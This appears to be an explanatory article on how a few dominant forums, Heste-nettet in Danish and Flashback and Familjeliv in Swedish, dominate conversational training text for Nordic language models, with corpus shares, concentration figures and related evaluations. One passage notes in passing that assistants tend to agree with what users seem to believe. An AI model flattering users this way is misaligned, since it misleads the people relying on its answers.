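# How a few dominant web forums shape the values of language models in smaller languages

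## How forum text enters a model and what is meant by its values

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large collection of text that developers gather mostly from the web. Informal writing in English is spread across thousands of sites. In some smaller languages, meaning those with far less text on the web than English, one or two discussion forums supply a large part of the informal conversation that developers can collect. Danish is one of these languages. *The Danish Gigaword Corpus* (Derczynski, Ciosici and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of about a billion words in which a horse forum, Heste-nettet, accounts for some 88 percent of the social media text. If most of the informal Danish in a model's training comes from one such site, the model's answer to a Dane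 who asks how to handle a quarrel with a neighbour may reflect the manners and opinions of that site's users.

### From corpus to assistant

Developers build a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each position in the corpus. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, gives the example of the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might give "participants" 8 percent, "women" 6 percent and "men" 5 percent. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. Nobody marks passages as good or bad, so the model learns to produce rude replies from the corpus in the same way that it learns to produce courteous ones.

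The result is a base model. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since either could plausibly follow on a web page. According to *From Tokens To Agents*, base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, often including misinformation and toxicity (insulting, hateful or obscene language).

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good answers, still by next-token prediction. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, used roughly 13,000 such demonstrations, while newer systems often use millions, some written by other models. Next comes preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. In the older version, people rank answers and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Developers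 then train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly, while limiting how far the model can drift so that it still produces fluent text. Direct preference optimisation, a newer version, trains the model directly on the pairs, without the second network.

The preferences can come from a language model instead of people. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a current open model, describes preference tuning for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following in which another language model scored the candidate answers. Forums can also enter at this late stage, because some developers have used upvotes on Reddit, the large English-language discussion site, as a record of what people prefer. Whether people or models do the judging, the language has mostly been English. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists almost entirely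 English data and unrepresentative human labellers among the limits of early instruction tuning.

Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how pretraining text about AI affects a model's later behavior, used about four billion tokens in its example-answer stage, and each run of preference tuning took five hours on six processors. GPT-SW3, a model for the Nordic languages, processed about 320 billion tokens in pretraining. The two projects are unrelated, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude. Despite this smaller volume, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent gains in capability to post-training.

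Conversational text, meaning informal written exchanges such as forum threads and comments, is useful for training assistants because it contains examples of how people ask for advice, disagree, tease and apologise. Statutes and encyclopaedia articles contain few. It is easy to overestimate how much informal text a corpus contains. The part of the Danish Gigaword Corpus labelled "conversation" has 239.4 million words, of which 130.1 million come from film subtitles, 108.4 million from parliamentary debates and 0.7 million from transcripts of spontaneous talk. Since example answers are mostly in English, a model presumably learns how Danes write to one another largely from pretraining, where few sources other than forums contain such writing.

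### Why smaller languages run short

Part of the explanation is the number of speakers. About six million people speak Danish, and the University of Southern Denmark reports that only about 22 percent of the training data for one model built for Danish is in Danish. But conversational text is spread much more unevenly across languages than text overall. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) describes training data with 65.61 gigabytes of conversational text in Swedish, 2.84 in Danish, 0.57 in Norwegian and 0.07 in Icelandic. Norwegian has nearly half as much text overall as Swedish but less than a hundredth as much conversational text.

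Copyright rules out much of the text that does exist in smaller languages. In Norway, developers mostly cannot train on recent books and newspapers without infringing someone's rights, according to *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, a page from NTNU, the country's main technical university. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* found that adding books and newspapers tended to improve Norwegian models, although fiction seemed to harm them. In December 2025 the Norwegian government, through the National Library of Norway, reached an agreement that allows lawful training on copyrighted press material. The library's Borealis models, launched in August 2026, use newspaper text under terms that compensate the publishers (Sigma2, *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it*, 2026). This is a considerable change, but newspapers are edited prose,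 so the agreement adds little conversational text.

The sources on Danish corpora describe no comparable settlement. *Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the makers of a leading Danish model withdrew it after legal threats, and that the Nordic Pile, the corpus behind GPT-SW3, was never released, presumably because of copyright. Developers who want to avoid legal risk rely on text that the law requires to be open. Laws, court cases and the tax code make up about 30 percent of the Danish Gigaword Corpus. Iceland's main corpus had a similar slant. *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes it as mostly news, legal documents and other copy-edited text, to which its compilers added forum and social media writing only later.

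Social networks carry a great deal of everyday writing that could fill the gap, but much of it is in closed groups and messaging apps that web crawlers cannot enter. Public posts are also difficult to use. Derczynski and colleagues distribute tweets only as identification numbers, with code for downloading them again, so that users can still delete what they wrote. Enevoldsen and colleagues leave out Twitter because of its licensing.

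An old public forum is easier to collect than other sources of conversational text. Anyone can read its threads without an account, the archive may go back decades, every page has the same layout, and one owner can give permission to use all of it. When the other sources are ruled out, such a site can become a dominant forum, one that supplies a large part of the conversational text in a language's corpus, even though nobody has judged it a good example of the language.

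### Measuring a forum's weight

How much a source counts in training depends on its size and on how often the developers repeat it. The mixture weight of source *i* is

wᵢ = (sᵢ × rᵢ) / Σⱼ (sⱼ × rⱼ)

where *s* is the size of a source, *r* is the number of times training passes over it, and the sum runs over all sources. A value of *r* below 1 means that the developers discarded part of the source.

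In GPT-SW3, repetition during training roughly doubled the weight of Swedish conversational text. This text makes up 5.4 percent of the cleaned collection by size, but training went over it 2.11 times, compared with only 0.15 times for English articles. Multiplying each source's size by its number of passes gives Swedish conversation, at 65.61 gigabytes, about 11.3 percent of the training mixture. Ekgren and colleagues report 10.34 percent, probably because they measure shares in tokens and sizes in bytes. Within the Swedish portion alone, conversation rises from 21 percent of the text collected to 29 percent of the text seen in training. The developers repeated text because they had less in the Nordic languages than they wanted, and more in English. A side effect of this scarcity is that the model trains more than once on whatever conversation exists.

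Mixture weight describes one source. To describe how far a whole category depends on a few sources, take each source's share *p* of that category, square the shares and add them up:

C = Σᵢ pᵢ²

This concentration is 1 when a single source supplies everything and 0.1 when ten sources supply equal parts. Its inverse is the number of equally sized sources that would give the same concentration. The "conversation" part of the Danish Gigaword Corpus, which includes subtitles and text from two parliaments, has a concentration of about 0.40, equivalent to two and a half equally sized sources.

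Both numbers depend on the choice of denominator. A forum may supply nine tenths of a corpus's conversational text but only a fifth of its total text, and which share matters more for the model's behaviour is an empirical question. Both numbers also depend on how the compilers listed their sources. General web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the largest category in GPT-SW3's training mix, at nearly 35 percent. Any forum threads in it count as "web", so a table of sources can understate the amount of forum text and, if the threads come from many sites, overstate how concentrated it is.

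### What counts as a model's values

"Values" here means three things that researchers can measure in a model's output: its manner towards people, its stereotypes about groups, and the opinions and moral judgements it states. None of them requires that a model hold convictions. The three can also vary independently, so a forum with polite manners might still be full of prejudice.

The usual measure of manner is a toxicity rate. Researchers give the model a set of openings, score its continuations with an automatic classifier and report the share above some threshold. They need many samples per opening because the same prompt yields different text on different runs. They also need a comparison, because a toxic continuation in Danish does not prove a forum's influence. Derczynski and colleagues warn that models trained only on uncurated web text quickly produce toxic language. The classifier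 catches insults and slurs far better than sarcasm, condescension or coldness, and it may count friendly swearing as abuse. A classifier trained on English comments will also make more mistakes in Finnish.

Stereotype tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, for instance one in which an immigrant steals a bicycle and one in which a native-born person does. The researcher computes the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, then calculates the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped version is more probable. A score of 50 percent means no overall preference. A model that barely handles the language will also score near 50 percent because it can't make sense of the sentences, so low bias in a small language is hard to tell from low competence. Pairs translated from American tests carry American stereotypes and may leave out the groups that Danes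 or Finns are actually prejudiced against. A difference in probability between two given sentences is also only indirect evidence of what the model would write to a user.

The third kind of measure comes from opinion research. Researchers give the model survey questions or moral dilemmas and compare the spread of its answers with the spread in some population. With a base model, they can read the probabilities of the answer options directly, so the model does not need to follow instructions. Answers may change with the wording of a question or the order of the options, and a forced choice can produce an opinion that would never appear in free conversation. Assistants also tend to agree with what the user seems to believe, and *From Tokens To Agents* notes that preference tuning amplifies a liberal lean that reflects the annotators. Opinions measured in a finished assistant therefore combine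 the influence of the forum with that of the annotators, and the questionnaire cannot separate the two.

### The chain from forum to assistant

For a forum to shape the values of a finished assistant, four things must hold:

1. The forum is over-represented, in that its share of the conversational text in training exceeds its share of what speakers of the language write to one another.
2. Its users differ from other speakers in manner, stereotypes or opinions.
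3. The model learns the difference, so that its output in that language shifts towards the forum.
4. Post-training leaves the shift in place.

Over-representation is only partly easy to establish. Anyone with the corpus can count the forum's share of it, but what people write in total is unknown, and Derczynski and colleagues concede that it is difficult to measure how common each genre is among Danish users. This hardly matters in extreme cases, since no single website plausibly hosts nine tenths of a country's informal writing, but the argument is weaker when the forum's share is 20 or 30 percent.

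It is harder to tell whether the users differ than a forum's reputation suggests. The Danish compilers removed user information from social media text to protect privacy, so the corpus does not show who wrote a thread. Evidence has to come from studies of the forum's users or from comparing its text with other text. If the users turn out to be fairly ordinary, their dominance reduces the model's variety somewhat but has little effect on its values.

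There are serious arguments both for and against expecting a dominant forum to shape how a model writes in general. Next-token training teaches a model which patterns are frequent, and generation favours typical patterns over rare ones, so when one forum supplies most of the conversational text, its habits become the typical ones. But prediction also depends on context. A model can learn that a certain tone belongs to forum threads, use it when the prompt looks like a thread, and write quite differently when the prompt looks like a letter to the tax office. It can also learn conversational habits from other languages. GPT-SW3's training data, for example, contained more conversational text in English than in Swedish. How strongly a forum's influence appears may therefore depend on which prompts a researcher chooses.

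Post-training could undo the shift, since both of its stages change the probabilities that pretraining produced. But the older form of preference tuning is designed to keep the model close to where it started. And when the training pairs are in English, their effect on answers in Danish depends on cross-lingual transfer, a model's ability to use behaviour it learned in one language when working in another.

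A count of words in a corpus is evidence only about the first of these conditions. Tests of a finished assistant measure the outcome, but they cannot identify the forum as the cause, because the general web, the English text and the annotators may also have influenced it. To isolate the forum's effect, researchers have to pretrain otherwise identical models with and without the forum, give them the same post-training, and compare them in the language concerned.

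## Danish: a horse forum as the open source of everyday written language

Danes have used the forum Heste-nettet ("the horse net") since 1997 to discuss horses and much else. Danish Foundation Models' *Dataset Card for Hestenettet*, which documents the forum's text for people who train models, describes Heste-nettet as a debate forum on a wide range of everyday topics. Danish Foundation Models is a state-funded research collaboration that builds language models and corpora for Danish. The forum's place in such corpora has made the national news several times, and Danish Foundation Models links to a report by the public broadcaster DR about the forum as a possible basis for artificial intelligence in Danish.

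### How copyright favoured the forum

Volunteers compiled the Danish Gigaword Corpus without project funding and wanted anyone to be able to download it, train on it and pass it on. Derczynski and colleagues therefore took only openly licensed text, which ruled out most journalism. News makes up 40 million of the corpus's 1,045 million words, and three quarters of it comes from a collection of national newspapers whose articles the compilers could use only in altered form. They limited quotations to 200 words, mixed up sentences, disguised names and replaced rare words with others of similar frequency (*The Danish Gigaword Project*, 2020). In one example, a sentence about sardines in the fridge becomes one about divorce cases in the insurance company. A model can learn Danish grammar from the altered text, but not much about what Danes say to each other.

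Laws and government records carry no such restrictions. According to a Bloomberg report retold by Talking Points Memo, an American news site, official Danish was free to use but too far from how people speak and write, so developers turned to the horse forum, which had become one of the busiest discussion sites in the language. This explanation fits the corpus but is slightly too simple, because the compilers in 2021 also had tweets and 101 million words of general web text. Those sources were dropped only when a later project applied the licence rule more strictly.

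That project was Danish Dynaword, a corpus that its makers keep extending. Enevoldsen and colleagues started from the public parts of the Gigaword corpus and required every source to have an open licence, documented well enough for others to check. They removed the tweets, the web text from Common Crawl and a few copyrighted subtitles, and they dropped the altered newspaper articles as incoherent. They kept the forum because its text is under CC-0, a dedication that lets anyone copy, change and train on it without asking. The licence requirement, which was meant to prevent legal trouble, also removed every other source of social media text.

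### A falling share and a complete hold

The forum supplies 228.9 million words of the Gigaword corpus, or 21.9 percent of the total. Legal text is the larger category, but the forum is the largest single source. The next largest, the official database of laws and regulations, has 188.4 million words.

The social media part of the corpus has 261.4 million words, of which the forum supplies 87.6 percent. The rest is tweets, with 32.0 million words of general discussion and 0.5 million about the 2019 parliamentary election. The concentration of this part is

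C = (228.9 / 261.4)² + (32.0 / 261.4)² + (0.5 / 261.4)² ≈ 0.767 + 0.015 + 0.000 ≈ 0.78

which is equivalent to about 1.3 equally sized sources. The tweets also add less variety than their word count suggests, since nearly all of them date from April to June 2020, when the compilers searched Twitter for the 250 most frequent Danish words.

For many users of the corpus, the concentration was already 1, because anyone who did not download the tweets again from their identification numbers had social media text only from the forum. In the copy of *DAGW* offered by the corpus-search service Sketch Engine, for example, the social media section consists entirely of forum text and makes up 21.5 percent of the corpus.

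The forum makes up a much smaller share of Dynaword than of the Gigaword corpus. According to Danish Foundation Models' *Danish Dynaword*, version 1.2.14 contains 6.78 billion tokens, of which the forum accounts for 389 million, or 5.7 percent. In Gigaword, the forum supplied 87.6 percent of the social media category, which made up 25 percent of the corpus, so its overall share was 21.9 percent. In Dynaword, the forum is the only social media source, but the category has shrunk to 5.7 percent of the corpus.

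| Corpus | Total size | Forum text | Forum's share of the whole | Forum's share of social media text | Concentration of social media text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Gigaword (2021) | 1,045M words | 228.9M words | 21.9% | 87.6% | 0.78 |
| Gigaword as hosted by Sketch Engine | 1,198M tokens | 257.1M tokens | 21.5% | 100% | 1 |
| Dynaword 1.2.7 | 4.8B tokens | 389.3M tokens | 8.1% | 100% | 1 |
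| Dynaword 1.2.14 | 6.78B tokens | 389.3M tokens | 5.7% | 100% | 1 |

Word counts and token counts are not directly comparable, because Dynaword's tokeniser splits many Danish words into more than one token, but the shares are close enough for this purpose.

The forum's text did not change between the two versions of Dynaword. Almost all of Dynaword's growth came from 1.03 billion tokens of newspapers from 1660 to 1849 and 845 million tokens of administrative publications. Neither contains examples of how people now write to one another. Whether such additions weaken the forum's influence depends on how strictly a model separates different kinds of text. If it learns to write informal Danish mainly from informal text, more administrative prose should have little effect on its tone in a chat.

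The forum's hold is complete only if social media is counted separately from "conversation", as it is in both corpora. They put film subtitles and parliamentary debates under conversation, and merging the two categories would reduce the forum's share to 46 percent in the Gigaword corpus and 44 percent in Dynaword. But subtitles and debates are poor substitutes for written conversation. The subtitles come mostly from big-budget films, so many are presumably translations from English. The Danish parliament's linguists edit hesitations, restarts and mistakes out of its transcripts, and its members speak one at a time, sometimes from a prepared text.

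A small amount of written conversation comes from outside the forum. Dynaword includes 6.14 million tokens of discussion among Wikipedia editors, labelled "encyclopedic". Counting these as conversational text lowers the forum's share of that category from 100 to 98 percent. Some of the research conversations in the Gigaword corpus also took place through a chat tool, but they add very little text.

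### Who writes there, and under what rules

It is much harder to establish whether the forum's users differ from other Danes than how much they have written. Derczynski and colleagues label both the dialect and the socio-economic status of the forum's text "mixed", without giving figures. *The Danish Gigaword Project* describes eleven sources, even a collection of some 400,000 words in the dialect of the island of Bornholm, but not the forum. The dataset card from Danish Foundation Models doesn't give the number of users, their age or their sex. A riding forum may attract more women and girls than men, but that is a guess and can't support an argument about values.

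Individual posts show that some of the talk on the forum has nothing to do with riding. The example in the dataset card opens with "Isn't it cute?" and goes on to complain about people who apparently read every post on the site. *DANSK ner*, a dataset for training programs to recognise names, includes a sentence from the forum by a pupil who is angry that a teacher has separated three best friends, so at least one writer was of school age. Two posts are too few to show how much of the forum is like this.

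Researchers also can't use the date labels to find out whether the forum's tone changed over two decades. The example post has a creation date of "2000 to 2022", although the compilers added the post in October 2020, so the range is evidently a placeholder for the whole source.

The moderators' rules matter as much as the users, since posts that moderators deleted before the compilers collected the threads never reached a model. The dataset card does not describe these rules. Enevoldsen and colleagues, who made the corpus, did not filter it for tone. They checked that the text was Danish, coherent and readable, removed duplicates and short documents, and left further filtering to whoever trains a model. Their project's note on bias gives one source as an example, the works of N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century writer with nationalist views and a critical attitude towards Germans. The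 note does not mention the forum, which supplies 37 times as much text as Grundtvig's works.

The forum's over-representation in Danish is well documented, but the difference between its users and other Danish speakers is still an assumption. The forum might be friendlier than average Danish writing online, harsher, or about the same.

### Which Danish models learned from it

Munin, an early model from Danish Foundation Models, has the most direct link to the Gigaword corpus. According to its *Model Card for Munin 7B Alpha*, the developers continued pretraining Mistral 7B, an existing base model, on the corpus. If they used all sections in proportion to their size, more than a fifth of the text in this stage came from the forum. Munin is also a base model, with no moderation mechanisms to restrain what it learned. GPT-SW3 was trained on the Gigaword corpus too, as part of the Nordic Pile.

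Danish Foundation Models later used Dynaword to train a base model, *DFM-Decoder-open-v0-7b-pt*. The developers continued the pretraining of Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, with another 30 billion tokens, two thirds of them from Dynaword version 1.2.12. They left out four of Dynaword's sources (a treebank, the works of one author, a regional news collection and a dialect site) but kept the forum. The forum's share of Dynaword was 8.1 percent in version 1.2.7 and 5.7 percent in version 1.2.14, so it was presumably between these in 1.2.12. If the sources were sampled in proportion to size, the forum would make up about 4 to 5 percent of the training mixture, and each thread would appear three or four times. This share is modest, but it includes nearly all the written conversation in the Danish part of the mixture.

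When developers accept text without an open licence, their corpus can be larger and less dependent on one site, as with SnakModel, from 2024. Its developers continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 7B on 13.6 billion words of Danish, then trained it on 3.7 million Danish pairs of instructions and answers. *SnakModel* (Zhang, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus as strictly curated and drawn from diverse sources, which leaves open whether the forum is one of them. Even if the corpus includes all the forum text from Gigaword, one copy of that text would make up only 1.7 percent of the total, though web crawls might add further copies of the forum's threads.

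The current flagship model of Danish Foundation Models departs from this pattern by skipping ordinary pretraining on web text. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 1.78 billion parameters and trains from the beginning on tasks with answers. Each pass covers 70.5 billion tokens for the first version and 103 billion for its successor, Mimir 1.5. About a quarter of the first version's tokens are Danish.

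Mimir uses passages from Dynaword as exercises. The developers damaged the passages, cut out stretches, removed the endings or shuffled the paragraphs, and the model had to produce the original wording. This would not neutralise the tone of a forum post, because the correct answer is the author's own text. But the exercises make up only 0.99 billion tokens per pass, and the forum's proportional share would be about 57 million, less than a thousandth of the training data. Judging by their names, several other training sets also seem to derive from Dynaword, the largest with 3.54 billion tokens. Even with all of these counted in full, the forum would make up less than half a percent of the training data. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues do not name the forum, so these figures assume that they drew on Dynaword's sources evenly.

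Mimir, the newest Danish model, probably gets much of its conversational manner from sources other than the horse forum. Its first training set includes 366 million tokens of Danish and English chat that Google's Gemma 4 wrote and then checked. The developers also had Gemma translate a large English collection of instructions and answers into Danish. They made agreements to use the encyclopaedia Lex.dk and book descriptions and reviews from DBC. These agreements ease the copyright restrictions a little, but like the newspaper agreement in Norway, they provide edited prose. Mimir relies less on the horse forum because Gemma now supplies the informal Danish, along with whatever manners and opinions Gemma has.

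### Tests of skill, and none of values

The developers of these models say they care about values. The University of Copenhagen's *Danish Foundation Models* calls for models that can handle tasks where understanding Danish norms and values is important. Lundgreen (2026), in *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models*, traces the project partly to a worry that Danish values and institutions would become marginal in AI development led by the largest countries and companies.

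The developers' tests measure abilities and knowledge rather than values. The evaluation of DFM-Decoder covers sentiment classification, name recognition, grammatical acceptability, reading comprehension, summarisation, knowledge and common sense. The model's average score on these tasks in Danish rose from 24.2 to 37.4 after the extra pretraining. Danish Foundation Models warns that the model may reflect social biases in its training data and produce toxic text, but reports no measurement of either. The SnakModel evaluation used eight tasks on language and culture. For Mimir, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues ran 20 benchmarks, ten of them Danish. On Daisy, the Danish benchmark about culture, Mimir 1.5 scored highest of the models compared, with only 12.3 percent exact answers. Questions about culture can show whether a model knows a Danish custom, but not how it addresses people or what it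 says about immigrants.

Two audits of Mimir found very few memorised passages, with copied stretches of 50 tokens or more from at most 0.015 percent of the documents in any category. This is reassuring about copyright but has little bearing on a forum's influence, because a model can pick up a dismissive tone without repeating a sentence word for word. The audits also did not cover the openly licensed sources.

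The closest thing to a comparison is an experiment by Enevoldsen and colleagues on the quality of the two corpora. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 on the Gigaword corpus, on an equally large portion of Dynaword, and on all of Dynaword. One set of models started from random parameters, and the other from Google's pretrained model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training on all of Dynaword instead of the Gigaword corpus improved perplexity by 26 percent on average for the models that started from random parameters, but by only 5.9 percent for those that started from the pretrained model.

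This difference matters for values because Munin, SnakModel and DFM-Decoder all began as models that somebody else had pretrained, and in such models the choice of Danish corpus seems to have a much weaker effect. However, perplexity doesn't measure tone, and a small average improvement could hide a large change in one kind of writing. The six test sets were a treebank, fiction, dialect text, Wikipedia articles and two collections of news, and none consisted of informal conversation.

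The experiment also can't isolate the forum's effect. The forum's share fell from about a fifth in the Gigaword corpus to less than a tenth in the full Dynaword, but the shares of laws, books and parliamentary records changed too. It would be fairly easy to compare Danish models trained with and without the forum, since Dynaword labels every document by source and the models could be as small as those in this experiment. The result would partly depend on what replaced the forum. If crawled web pages took its place, the model's output might well be ruder, given Derczynski and colleagues' warning about uncurated web text.

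Without such a test, the best-known claim about the forum is conjecture. Talking Points Memo concluded that Danish AI would probably have a strong bias towards horses and related topics. Its writer, who could read very little Danish, had visited the site and found it still mostly about riding, whereas Danish Foundation Models stresses the forum's range of everyday topics. Neither gives a count of threads by subject. A model trained heavily on the forum might mention horses more often than other models, especially when a prompt looks like the start of a thread. That would be a bias in subject matter, and it would not show whether the model had also adopted the way the forum's users treat a newcomer or what they think of people unlike themselves.

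## Swedish: Flashback and Familjeliv in two generations of models

The Danish horse forum is in Danish corpora because its text has an open licence. Swedish developers also used text without an open licence, including text from two of the country's largest forums. On Flashback, people anonymously discuss almost anything, while Familjeliv ("family life") is mainly for parents and people who hope to become parents. Social scientists have studied how people write on both sites, especially Flashback, so there is some evidence about their norms, unlike for the Danish forum.

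### What people write on the two forums

Flashback opened in 1996 and has sections on computers, economics, sports, science, politics and other subjects, but it is known mainly for discussions of topics such as prostitution, drugs and conspiracy theories. Norlund and Stenbom (2021), in *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, call it arguably the biggest single source of general conversational text in Sweden.

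Nearly everything posted on Flashback stays online. *Extremist narratives in the digital mainstream* (Stoencheva and Mileva Boshkoska, 2024) reports that users may not edit or delete their posts, that moderators remove little except duplicates, spam and off-topic posts, and that the owners moved the servers out of the EU to avoid Swedish rules on hate speech. Anyone can read the threads without an account, so a crawler will find posts that most other sites would have deleted.

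Stoencheva and Mileva Boshkoska cite a 2019 survey in which 33 percent of Swedes read Flashback occasionally and 1 percent read it daily. The forum had just over a million members in 2017, according to Karlstad University's *Flashback och traditionella medier* (2017), an article about how the press portrays it. Newspapers tended to describe Flashback as a threat to democratic values, and several national news outlets quoted the title of a thread that called the terrorist Anders Behring Breivik a hero. This coverage is poor evidence about the forum as a whole, which also contains two decades of threads on subjects such as cars and cooking.

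Research on the posts themselves is better evidence, although most of it concerns politics. Stoencheva and Mileva Boshkoska collected 33,731 comments from Flashback's immigration section from the first half of 2023, used a program to sort them into 15 topics, and analysed a sample of the most typical ones. Most of the discussion was about everyday problems that the writers blamed on immigration, but the comments also included openly extremist statements and conspiracy theories. Their paper also cites earlier research in which Flashback helped to spread "culture enricher", a far-right term for immigrants, into wider Swedish use. The immigration section is the forum's fourth largest, with over 2.3 million comments by March 2024, but it is only one section. In *Immigrant-critical alternative media in online conversations*, Yantseva, Vega and Magnani analysed more than 9,000 conversations from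 an election period and found that users shared media from across a wide ideological spectrum.

The targets of hate on Flashback also depend on how anonymous its users are. For *Cyberhate Anonymity and the Risk of Being Exposed* (2018), von Essen and Jansson had a research assistant classify a random sample of posts from the forum's political discussions by hand, then used the results to build a program that predicts hateful content. In *Misogynistic and Xenophobic Hate Language Online* (2020), they found that when an outside event made writers less anonymous, hate against foreign residents fell but hate against women rose. They suspect that some users wrote fewer hateful posts and that others changed targets. A copy of the whole archive mixes posts from before and after such changes, so it does not represent one fixed set of prejudices.

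Familjeliv is less different from Flashback than its gentler reputation suggests. *Småprat* (Adewumi, Brännvall and colleagues, 2021) describes Familjeliv as a site for adults with questions about pregnancy, parenthood and running a home, with more than a million visitors a day in 2016. For *Authoritarianism in the discourse of online forums* (2023), Ekström read 79 threads from both sites about disorder in schools, gang crime and transgender people, looking for authoritarian values (demands for conformity and submission, and aggression). He said in an interview for NordMedia Network's *Authoritarianism Behind the Screen* that such views were more common on Flashback but also common on Familjeliv in the threads about schools and crime.

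A qualitative reading of 79 threads on three contentious subjects can't show how common such views are on either forum. People who discuss gang crime probably demand harsher punishment in many places, and Ekström did not compare the forums with what Swedes write elsewhere. The evidence that users differ from other speakers is therefore stronger for Flashback than for the horse forum, but it covers only a few political subjects. These studies have no data on most of what Swedes ask about on either site, such as car repairs and babies who won't sleep.

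### A model trained only on Flashback

Norlund and Stenbom trained Flashback-GPT only on a complete, unfiltered copy of Flashback, which makes it the extreme case of one forum dominating a model's training data. It had 1.4 billion parameters, about as many as the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and took a week to train on 16 processors. Norlund and Stenbom recognised that the text might pass on unwanted biases but chose to start with all of it. They kept the quotations that users include to show whose post they are answering, so that the model had the context of each reply.

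To test whether the model could take part in forum discussions on many subjects, the researchers held back 120 threads from training, spread across twelve of the forum's main sections, and kept only the first two or three posts of each. They then made a second version of each thread with the last post written by the model. Two groups of three annotators each read 60 threads with the original ending and 60 with the model's, with no overlap. They answered two questions about the last post: whether anything suggested that a human had not written it, and whether it added information to the discussion. The majority answer was used for each question.

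| | Flashback-GPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 68% | 95% |
| Informative | 48% | 83% |
| Both | 46% | 83% |

The result in the first row is less certain than it looks, because all three annotators agreed about humanlikeness in only 48 percent of the threads the model completed, compared with 79 percent of the originals. Norlund and Stenbom also limited the comparison to threads in which the human reply had at most 200 characters.

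Three sections (Society, Politics, and Culture and media) supplied 41 percent of the training data, yet the model did worse than average in all of them. If this result is real, more training text on a subject did not make the model better at discussing it. But the result could easily be due to chance, since an even spread would give ten threads per section, and Norlund and Stenbom say the sample is too small for statistical conclusions.

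The model also often imitated moderators, replying that a thread was a duplicate and that it was locking the thread, because moderators post such notices all over Flashback. Norlund and Stenbom suppressed these replies by banning certain words, such as "mod". Next-token training can distort a model's imitation of a forum in this way, turning a stock phrase that moderators repeat into a typical reply, even though an ordinary user would never write it.

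The study did not measure the model's values or score its replies for insults, stereotypes or political opinions, and a vicious reply could count as humanlike just as a kind one could. The closest evidence is a remark by the annotators that the model gave short, straight answers and vented thoughts and opinions less than people did. The method of generating text probably explains part of this result, which may seem surprising for a model trained only on Flashback. Norlund and Stenbom used a variant of beam search, which develops several continuations at once and favours the most probable ones. This tends to produce generic replies. A more random method might have produced more opinions, and perhaps more abuse. Norlund and Stenbom warned that the forum contains toxic text and that the model's biases needed further study.

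Adewumi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Familjeliv in the same year. They took DialoGPT, a small chatbot model trained on English Reddit conversations, and continued its training on about 1.6 million lines from the parenting forum. Seven annotators judged 57.3 percent of its replies humanlike, compared with 92.1 percent for people. A version trained on Swedish Reddit threads reached only 19.8 percent, but it had far less data, and a larger share of it was in English. The experiment shows that a model can learn passable Swedish small talk from a single forum. Adewumi and colleagues warned that their models might produce stereotypes or offensive language, but they did not measure this either.

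### The forums' share of GPT-SW3

GPT-SW3 was a much larger project. Developers at AI Sweden, the national centre for applied artificial intelligence, meant it to be a general model for Swedish and later for the other Nordic languages. The first version, which Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2022) describe in *Lessons Learned from GPT-SW3*, had 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 gigabytes of Swedish text. The next version came in several sizes, up to 40 billion parameters, and was trained on the Nordic Pile, 1.2 terabytes of text in Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English, with some programming code.

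*The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023) lists 33.75 gigabytes of text from Flashback and 29.48 from Familjeliv. Conversational text makes up 65.61 of the 314.48 gigabytes of Swedish in the corpus. The paper does not break down the forums' text by language, but nearly all of it is presumably Swedish. The table below assumes that all of it is, and that training repeated text from both forums equally often.

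| Source | Size | Share of Swedish conversational text | Share of all Swedish text | Estimated share of GPT-SW3's training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashback | 33.75 GB | 51.4% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Familjeliv | 29.48 GB | 44.9% | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Everything else | 2.38 GB | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Total | 65.61 GB | 100% | 20.9% | 10.3% |

On these assumptions, the two forums supply 96 percent of the Swedish conversational text. The small remainder probably consists of political speeches, which make up 0.73 gigabytes, and Swedish threads from Reddit. The concentration is

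C ≈ 0.514² + 0.449² + 0.011² + 0.025² ≈ 0.47

which is equivalent to about 2.1 equally sized sources. Danish social media text in the Gigaword corpus had a concentration of 0.78, so Swedish depends on two forums where Danish depends on one. The English part of the Nordic Pile is also concentrated, since Reddit appears to supply about two thirds of its conversational text. But Reddit is divided into many communities with different subjects and moderators, and this measure counts it as a single source.

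Ekgren and colleagues trained GPT-SW3 on Swedish conversational text for as many passes as on Swedish books, and twice as many as on Swedish web pages from Common Crawl. Only Wikipedia got more passes, but Swedish Wikipedia is so small that it made up only 0.29 percent of the mixture. By the estimate in the table, the model trained on more than thirty times as much text from the two forums as from Swedish Wikipedia.

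The cleaning rules also let more rough language through from forums than from other web pages. Öhman and colleagues removed any Common Crawl page that contained four flagged words, three different flagged words, or too many for its length, but they did not apply this filter to conversational text. One reason may be that forum threads are long. The average Flashback thread in the corpus is 11.57 kilobytes, or roughly two thousand words, so a fixed limit would have removed long threads for a little swearing. Much of the coarse Swedish in GPT-SW3's training data presumably came from the forums, since the filter had removed some of the coarse language from web pages.

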